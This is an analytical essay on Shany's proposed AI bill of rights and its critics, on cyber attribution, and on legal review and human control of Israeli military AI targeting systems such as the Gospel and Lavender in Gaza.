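Shany acknowledges that much of this list builds on existing rights. The largest additions are the rights to a human decision and to human interaction, along with parts of the rights concerning transparency and manipulation. He is more specific about accountability than the Federmann Center was in its joint comments on Israel's AI policy, where it asked for a regulatory tool without choosing one.

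None of the seven rights is absolute. A state could limit them if it did so by law, for a legitimate aim, and no more than was necessary and proportionate. Poorer states could extend access gradually. A company could sometimes withhold details of an algorithm to protect intellectual property or to stop people from gaming it. Shany also concedes that the most sophisticated systems may currently be impossible to explain well, in which case society has to choose between going without them and using them without understanding them.

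The right not to be manipulated is probably the hardest to define. An advertisement that steers someone towards one of two similar products does little harm, and a campaign against smoking may do good. Some people treat an AI companion as a real person while knowing it isn't one. Shany expects the line between acceptable and unacceptable influence to emerge from individual cases, which is close to how his opponents want the whole subject to develop.

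Language is one area where access and equality overlap. Noa Mor's 2025 article *It's a Global Village (If You Speak the Right Language)*, on the publication list of Three Generations of Digital Human Rights, deals with language models, participation and "digital sidelining". A chatbot that is free to everyone may still work badly in a marginalised language, perhaps because there was little text in that language to train it on. The 1966 treaty already forbids discrimination based on language, but it is unclear whether a developer's failure to collect more text would count as discrimination. Shany's proposal treats the ability of AI systems to work in minority and indigenous languages as part of the problem of bias.

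### A refused benefit

Suppose a city in the EU uses software to score applications for housing benefit. The software rates one woman's application as probably fraudulent, and an official confirms the refusal within seconds.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives her a right not to be subject to a decision with legal effects that rests solely on automated processing. The city would reply that an official made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led to the refusal of a loan. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Dror-Shpoliansky and Amir Cahane discussed the ruling on the Cyber Law Program's blog in 2024, asking in their title whether it was "rebooting" the right to a human decision-maker. The ruling would help the woman,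 because an official who confirms a score in seconds is plainly relying on it.

She could still lose, because Article 22 allows automated decisions that national law authorises, as long as the law has suitable safeguards. The AI Act offers a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which would help her find a mistake but would not entitle her to have a person decide.

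If she lived outside Europe, she might have to rely on the global treaties. She could claim discrimination, but that would be hard to prove without data on how the software treats other applicants. If the software was wrong about her but not biased, the treaties would probably help her even less.

Under Shany's bill, the city would have to tell her that it used an algorithm and explain, in words she could understand, how the system reached its result. She could ask for a person who could change the decision. Shany also lists the relationship between welfare officers and recipients among those that may require human contact. But he would accept an automated first decision if she had an effective appeal to a person, so the bill would add only modestly to her rights in Europe, mostly through narrower exceptions and a chance to talk to someone. It would add more in countries without laws like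 Europe's.

Some laws outside Europe restrict decisions made only by machines. China's data protection law lets people reject such a decision if it has significant effects. The African Union's Malabo Convention has a similar rule with no exception for consent. Shany reads such laws as a sign of growing support for new human rights, though a sceptic could equally say that states are addressing the problem without new rights.

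### The case for the rights we have

In *The Rights We Have Are Always On*, Kettemann and Böck (2024) call demands for new human rights "misguided". They wrote more than a year before the white paper, in a study that the Austrian foreign ministry helped to fund. They argue that existing rights apply online as they do offline, and that institutions need to adjust how they apply them. They ask, for example, whether a new right to "digital dignity" would achieve as much as making platforms bring their terms of service into line with basic legal standards. They accept that courts lag behind technology but think training and greater awareness can deal with this.

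Many human rights lawyers also fear "rights inflation", in which each right loses weight as the list grows. Announcing a gap in current law can do harm too, because a government facing a complaint about a biased welfare system could cite the campaign for an AI bill as evidence that the law doesn't cover the case.

Courts have a good record of adapting old treaties. They and other treaty bodies have extended the right to equality to cover sexual orientation, and freedom of conscience to cover refusal of military service. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has gone further and recognised control over one's personal data as a right in itself. In March 2026, Israel's Supreme Court ruled against blind reliance on AI output without needing an AI bill of rights. These examples are strong evidence that judges can protect people against AI without a new text, though they don't address Shany's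 objection that judges should not be the ones to do it.

Sectoral rules can be tailored to each setting. Human contact may matter greatly to a psychiatric patient but hardly at all to a driver with a parking ticket. Shany said in the University of Oxford interview that cutting the wait for a doctor from two weeks to two days would be a significant gain for human rights. If AI makes that possible, a strong right to see a human doctor could work against patients' health.

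States may not agree on a new text in any case. They concluded the last major global human rights treaty in 2006, and Shany expects them to resist any limits on AI that would reduce their power in security and military matters.

Shany replies that this pessimism is self-reinforcing, because the less likely a new treaty looks, the more people insist that nobody needs one, which makes it even less likely. He also points out that few AI cases reach human rights courts, because those courts hear complaints against states, while companies run most of the systems. The disagreement is partly about terminology. Kettemann and Böck themselves call internet access a fundamental right, while Shany counts it among the candidates for new rights.

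Shany held four consultations, with human rights centres in Oxford, Geneva, Harvard and Pretoria. Most participants accepted in principle that more detailed norms could build on existing rights, but they disagreed about whether a new bill was essential. Some preferred court rulings, academic case studies and sector-specific rules. In *Is it time to reconsider our human rights* (December 2025), Shany wrote that his work with these centres had made the value of a bill clear. He did not mention the disagreement.

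### Soft law and its precedents

Participants broadly agreed that a global treaty was unlikely and would probably be weak, and they were only slightly more hopeful about adding protocols to regional treaties. Shany therefore recommends a soft-law text, which an international organisation, a professional association, a civil society group or a university could adopt. Courts could use it to interpret existing treaties, and states could turn it into binding law later.

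This fits poorly with his complaint that judges lack a democratic mandate to extend treaties, since a text from a university does not give them one. Shany answers that his list is meant to invite debate, and that democratic bodies should settle each right's scope and limits. But he also counts influence on courts among the list's early benefits, and courts may well act before any parliament has debated it.

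His first precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Private groups began drafting declarations during the Second World War, when international agreement looked very unlikely. States adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948 and turned it into two binding treaties in 1966. This shows that soft law can become hard law, but the change took 18 years even with states behind the declaration from the start. Shany wants quick action because AI is moving fast, so this timetable doesn't help his case much.

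The UN business principles are a closer match, since they also concern companies. A UN sub-commission adopted an earlier set of norms in 2003, but the UN Commission on Human Rights soon rejected them. Ruggie then spent years building agreement, and the resulting principles influenced a 2024 EU law that requires large companies to check for human rights harms. Negotiations on a global treaty have continued for years, but Shany himself calls them futile so far. The precedent is good evidence that soft law can shape regional legislation, but not that it leads to a binding global treaty.

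A regional route may therefore be more realistic. In *Thinking globally, acting regionally*, a two-part post on the Cyber Law Program's blog, Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew presents regional human rights systems as important places to develop digital rights, partly because they can enforce those rights with local conditions in mind. Ayalew and Shany took this route in May 2025, when they sent their submission on AI to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights.

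### The crux

The hardest case for both sides is one in which a machine treats a person correctly. Suppose the software in the housing example was accurate and unbiased, used her data lawfully and gave a clear explanation. If she has no further claim, better use of existing rights could probably achieve most of what Shany wants. If she can still insist that a person decide, because it is degrading for a machine to have authority over her, then she needs a protection that existing law hardly provides.

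Evidence could settle part of the debate over new rights. Some of the experts Shany consulted asked for detailed case studies, and the most useful would follow people who challenged automated decisions under existing rights. If courts and treaty bodies regularly gave these people access to a human decision-maker, the case for a new right would weaken. If they turned people away because no existing right applied, there would be a real gap in protection. Whether a correct decision by a machine can be an indignity is a question of values, which Shany would leave to democratic debate.

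## How international law applies to cyber operations and military AI

The Federmann Center's lawyers studied cyber operations for several years before they wrote about AI in war. They generally hold that existing international law covers both, but states seldom release the facts needed to apply it. Tal Mimran, who has written the most about military AI, wants a person to make every decision to attack and each new system to undergo legal review before an army uses it. Critics doubt that people can properly check AI's suggestions as fast as Israel has used them in Gaza, and outsiders cannot inspect a secret review.

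### Cyber operations and the Tallinn Manual

Efrony and Shany (2018), in *A Rule Book on the Shelf*, compared the Tallinn Manual, the expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, with what states did in eleven cases after its first edition came out in 2013. They found it unclear whether states were ready to accept the manual's rules, and states differed in how much legal certainty they wanted. They thought the rules might become more attractive because states increasingly need to respond to cyberattacks together. Researchers can only study operations that become public, so the eleven cases are weak evidence of how states treat the rules in secret operations.

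Even states that are victims of cyberattacks often avoid describing them in legal terms. Shany and Schmitt (2020), in *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations*, gave several reasons. Speaking out may embarrass the victim, reveal its technical abilities and create pressure at home to retaliate. A state may also not want to commit itself to a reading of the law that could later restrict its own operations. Another possible reason is that no trusted body can confirm who was behind an attack.

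The Federmann Center and the Dutch foreign ministry funded a research project on whether states could create an international body to attribute cyber operations. In *The Prospects for an International Attribution Mechanism for Cyber Operations*, Shany, Schmitt and colleagues divide attribution into two tasks. Technical attribution traces an operation to a device and its user. Legal attribution establishes whether a state is responsible for that user, for instance because the user belongs to an intelligence agency or acts under the state's effective control. A victim state's right to respond with countermeasures or in self-defence largely depends on both.

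In *An International Attribution Mechanism*, Efrony called the effect of states' silence a "vicious cycle". Silence leaves states free to operate but blocks the binding rules and enforcement that might reduce attacks. He examined four existing arrangements for weapons control, including the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates, and three proposals for a cyber equivalent. He thought any such body would need the cooperation of states with strong intelligence services, because technical findings are rarely enough to hold a state responsible.

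Those states are the least likely to help. Shany and Schmitt concluded from the project's workshops that powerful cyber states had little interest in the idea, because they can identify attackers and respond on their own. Some also valued legal ambiguity, since they expected clear rules to restrain them but not their adversaries. Shany and Schmitt therefore aimed the proposal instead at states that cannot investigate attacks alone, states that want others to join them in naming an attacker, and organisations that impose cyber sanctions, such as the EU. This makes the plan more realistic, but the new body might still depend on intelligence from states that don't want such a body.

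### What carries over to AI

The clearest lesson the scholars themselves apply to AI is that disagreement between states holds back international rules. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Israel-Hamas War*, Mimran (2026) cites Efrony's work on the UN cyber talks when he explains why international rules on AI lag behind the technology. States put their own interests ahead of a common framework, so most new rules are domestic or regional.

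The comparison between military AI and cyber operations, where states stay silent and attribution is weak, is an inference and only partly holds. Israel talks about its military AI more openly than most states talk about their cyber operations. Mimran and Dahan call this openness unique in their April 2024 article, *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*. But announcing that a system exists reveals little about how officers used it in a particular strike. The missing facts also differ, because investigators may not know which state was responsible for a cyberattack. They usually know who carried out an air strike in Gaza, but not what the software suggested, who checked it or for how long, since only the army holds those records.

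### Mimran's case for a human decision

Mimran's tone has changed more than his conclusions. In *The IDF Introduces Artificial Intelligence to the Battlefield*, published by the Lieber Institute in March 2023, he and Lior Weinstein wrote that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had announced their use of AI prematurely and seemed to be learning by trial and error in battle. But they praised the army for using AI to complement human decisions rather than replace them.

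In February 2024, four months into the war in Gaza, Mimran and three co-authors wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* that talk of AI-driven "mass assassinations" by the Israeli army reflected misunderstandings of both armies and AI. They classified the Gospel, the target-suggestion system that had drawn most of the attention, as a decision-support tool because commanders may ignore its suggestions. Of the systems they discussed, they counted only the missile defences Iron Dome and David's Sling as autonomous weapons.

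Mimran has consistently held that a person must remain involved in the decision. Under international humanitarian law, an attack is judged by the standard of a reasonable military commander. Mimran takes this to mean a human commander, so he sees no legal basis for letting AI attack people or objects without human involvement. He adds that people improve the quality of decisions, make them more legitimate and can be held responsible for mistakes. He and Dahan also point to the growing debate about a right to a human decision-maker, a right Shany includes in his proposed AI bill of rights.

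The legal argument is less conclusive than it looks because lawyers developed the standard when only people could command. The standard is better evidence that a person must be responsible for an attack than that a machine may never decide to attack.

Until states agree on an international benchmark, Mimran wants armies to treat meaningful human control as a "discipline" built into procedures and habits. In Mimran's view, commanders should treat a system's data as a starting point and add their own judgment. They should also know which data a system uses, how it weighs them and where it is vulnerable, and use simulations to practise spotting its errors.

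### What a legal review would ask

Mimran's main safeguard is the legal review of weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. Mimran thinks this covers systems like the Gospel, because a "means of warfare" includes equipment that helps an army to attack. Mimran and Dahan divide the review into three stages:

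1. Does a treaty or customary rule prohibit or restrict this kind of system? They found no specific rule against military AI.
2. Would its use break a general prohibition, such as those protecting the environment? They answered that the Gospel does not do so directly, because it only supports decisions.
3. Is it compatible with the principles of humanity and the public conscience, which a provision known as the Martens Clause protects? They propose a ban on AI systems that decide without human input.

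Their second answer is too permissive. If a system passes because a person decides later, almost any targeting tool will pass, however often it is wrong. According to Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI*, both the Gospel and Lavender, a system that flags suspected militants, could in principle satisfy a formal review. The greater difficulty is how an army uses them, because the number of targets they produce makes the law harder to follow.

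A useful review would therefore have to cover the planned use as well as the software. Suppose a program scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The criteria in Mimran's 2026 article lead to questions like these:

- Can an analyst understand why the program gave someone a high score?
- Did the developers train it on diverse data, and does the army keep checking it for bias once it is in use?
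- Do the people who rely on it know its weaknesses?

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds the more demanding test of whether the army can foresee how the system will behave in the circumstances where it is used. Simulations can only partly show this, and data from one conflict may be a poor guide to another. For example, Lavender reportedly raises a person's score for frequently changing address and phone number, which many civilians would also do in a war that displaces large numbers of people.

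Mimran and Shany wrote a 2022 book chapter on integrating privacy concerns when developing and introducing new military or dual-use technologies. According to the 2024 Lieber Institute article, a review should in principle also cover human rights law, and may need experts from several fields when a system affects rights such as privacy. Reviewers of the scoring program would have to ask where the army got people's phone records and chat groups, and for what purpose. Human Rights Watch would forbid the use of data collected for one legitimate aim and repurposed for another.

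### Whether Israel must carry one out

Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 does not bind it as a treaty rule. It would still bind Israel if it had become customary law, but Mimran and his co-authors called that doubtful in 2024.

They find a second basis for legal reviews of new weapons in human rights law. Israel is a party to the 1966 treaty on civil and political rights. In October 2018, the UN Human Rights Committee, then chaired by Shany, adopted General Comment 36, which treats these reviews as part of protecting the right to life. But the comment interprets the treaty without binding states, and Israel hesitates to accept that human rights law applies alongside humanitarian law in armed conflict.

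Israel therefore probably has no clear duty to hold a formal review. But the customary rules on attacks still bind it, including the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. An army that has not examined a targeting system will struggle to know whether it is obeying those rules.

Mimran writes that the United States, which is also not a party to the protocol, conducts reviews "unlike Israel". He cites a 2002 article, which is weak evidence of what the Israeli army does now.

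### Shany on autonomous weapons

The Three Generations of Digital Human Rights publication list has two articles by Shany on military AI. Both concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. *To Use AI or Not to Use AI?* (2024) is about these weapons' "complicated relationship" with the right to life. *Programmed to Obey* (2025), co-written with Yahli Shereshevsky, is about the limits of law and the debate over meaningful human control.

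The right to life can support either side of that debate. Refusing to use a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers may lead to more deaths, but using a weapon may put lives at risk arbitrarily if no one can predict what it will do or answer for its errors. In General Comment 36, the committee wrote that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgment unless they have established that the use would comply with the right to life.

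Meaningful human control is harder to define. The campaign group Article 36, named after the provision on legal review, used the phrase in a policy paper in April 2013. Lawyers usually distinguish between a person "in the loop", who must approve each attack, and a person "on the loop", who can only intervene to stop one. A person in either role can still have too little time or information to supervise the weapon effectively.

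Mimran and Shany are both interested in keeping human decision-makers, and both treat human rights law as relevant to war. They differ most clearly in subject. Mimran mostly writes about tools that advise a commander, so he can point to the commander's approval as the safeguard. With a fully autonomous weapon, nobody approves each strike, so people have to exercise control earlier, by limiting where, when and against what it may operate.

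A familiar argument about the limits of law also goes beyond Mimran's review. Humanitarian law sets out whom an army may attack, but does not require the army to attack them. A soldier may hold fire out of pity or doubt, while a machine that follows the rules perfectly may never do so. A review limited to whether an attack would be lawful cannot detect the loss of this restraint, although the Martens Clause might leave room to consider it.

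### The competing accounts of Gaza

The Israeli army acknowledges that AI helps it find targets. On 2 November 2023 it announced that its AI system, the Gospel, had helped it strike 12,000 targets in Gaza, as the Washington Post recounted in a December 2024 investigation. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had previously produced 50 new targets there in a year, while the system produced 100 a day.

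Mimran reports that, according to the army, a trained analyst must then identify every target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. The target next goes to the "target room", where legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers examine it before a commander decides. The army says that it uses AI only at the intelligence stage and that the Gospel shows analysts the information behind its suggestions.

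Anonymous soldiers and officers have described much weaker checks. +972 Magazine, which first reported on Lavender in April 2024, wrote that officers spent about 20 seconds on each person the system suggested, often only to confirm that the target was male. The magazine put Lavender's error rate at about 10%. The Washington Post's sources said that the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction but cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction.

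| Question | The army's account | What anonymous sources told reporters |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A database that cross-references existing intelligence | A program that scores how likely someone is to be a militant |
| Who checks its output? | An analyst, an intelligence officer and the target room | Sometimes an officer for about 20 seconds, and in some cases nobody |
| How has AI affected civilians? | It has reduced collateral damage | It has supplied many more low-level targets while commanders accepted more civilian deaths |

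The last row mixes two issues: how many civilian deaths the army accepts per target, and how many targets a system finds. Mimran told the Washington Post that in 2014 the army accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, put the figure in this war at about 15 for a low-level militant. The army says its assessments follow the law. Commanders, not software, set these limits, but when a system finds many more low-level militants, commanders have many more occasions to apply a permissive limit.

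Human Rights Watch also did its own research on four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which increased the risk of civilian harm and unlawful attacks. These findings bear more on the tools' reliability than on whether any particular strike was illegal. Its 2026 briefing relies on +972's reporting for the 20-second checks. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* urges caution about claims of what these systems can do, since most details are secret and disinformation is widespread.

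### Whether human approval is real

Mimran and Dahan called +972's account "alarming" if accurate, but replied that Lavender's output is used at a very early stage and that lawyers and senior officers examine it later. That later review is a safeguard only if the reviewers can judge the output independently. According to the Washington Post's sources, senior commanders were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or human sources. An analyst could look up the underlying information, but a commander who did not know that software had produced the recommendation had no particular reason to ask about it.

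Thorough checks also take time. The Washington Post reported that vetting a suggestion took between three minutes and five hours, and that about 300 soldiers worked at the target centre early in the war. At those rates, one person would need between 500 and 50,000 hours to check 10,000 names, compared with about 56 hours at 20 seconds each. If +972's error rate is right, about 1,000 of the 10,000 people would be wrongly marked, and someone who only glanced at the screen would miss most of these errors.

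The law requires feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on the time available. Human Rights Watch's best argument is that an army that chooses a method producing targets faster than people can verify them has created its own time pressure, and should not be able to use it as an excuse. People also tend to trust a machine's output too much, especially under stress, which Mimran accepts as a serious problem. The argument is strongest for planned strikes on people at home, where the army can usually wait, and weaker when a rocket crew is about to fire.

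Defenders of the technology answer that slower decisions are not always better. AI can bring more sources to a commander's attention than analysts could gather in time, and Mimran does not rule out that it will improve compliance with the law. Blaise Misztal, of a pro-Israel security institute in Washington, told the Washington Post that finding enemy capabilities faster would shorten wars and reduce casualties. There is too little public evidence to confirm this for Gaza.

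Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. Israel could reply that its decisions already rest on human judgment, so a moratorium would not settle the dispute over how much the human checks achieve. Figures on how often the target room rejects AI suggestions would be more useful for that. A substantial rejection rate would suggest that reviewers scrutinize the suggestions. A very low rate could mean either that the software is accurate or that reviewers are careless, and to tell which, investigators would have to compare approved targets with what they later learned about the people killed.

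### Whether outsiders can trust a secret review

Even a careful review would leave the public relying on the army's own account. Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without government approval, so much of the evidence of failure comes from anonymous sources and most of the evidence of compliance from the army. Mimran, who has advised the army as a reservist, also relies largely on its published statements and letters. He may well be right about the procedures, but that wouldn't show how closely officers followed them in the first months of the war.

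Internal checks sometimes find problems. Two of the Washington Post's sources described an audit which found that language-processing software was less accurate than a human officer. An internal audit also found that some systems for Arabic misunderstood important slang. A review ought to find faults of this kind, but the public learned of them from a newspaper and does not know whether the army fixed them.

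A single review before first use would also go out of date. The Israeli army created an AI division in December 2025 and has since used AI to plan missions against Iran, according to Calcalist's *From drones to warnings*. If data from one conflict can mislead in another, a targeting tool that passed a review for Gaza would need another review before being used against Iran.

The centre's cyber research suggests a partial answer, although Shany and Schmitt did not propose it for AI. They asked how an international body could receive confidential evidence and when it should publish its findings. Outside experts with security clearance could examine a targeting system on similar terms, and the army could publish error rates and the number of rejected suggestions without revealing how it finds tunnels or rocket launchers. But the same research gives a reason to expect refusal, since powerful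 states saw little to gain from outside confirmation and wanted to keep their freedom of action.
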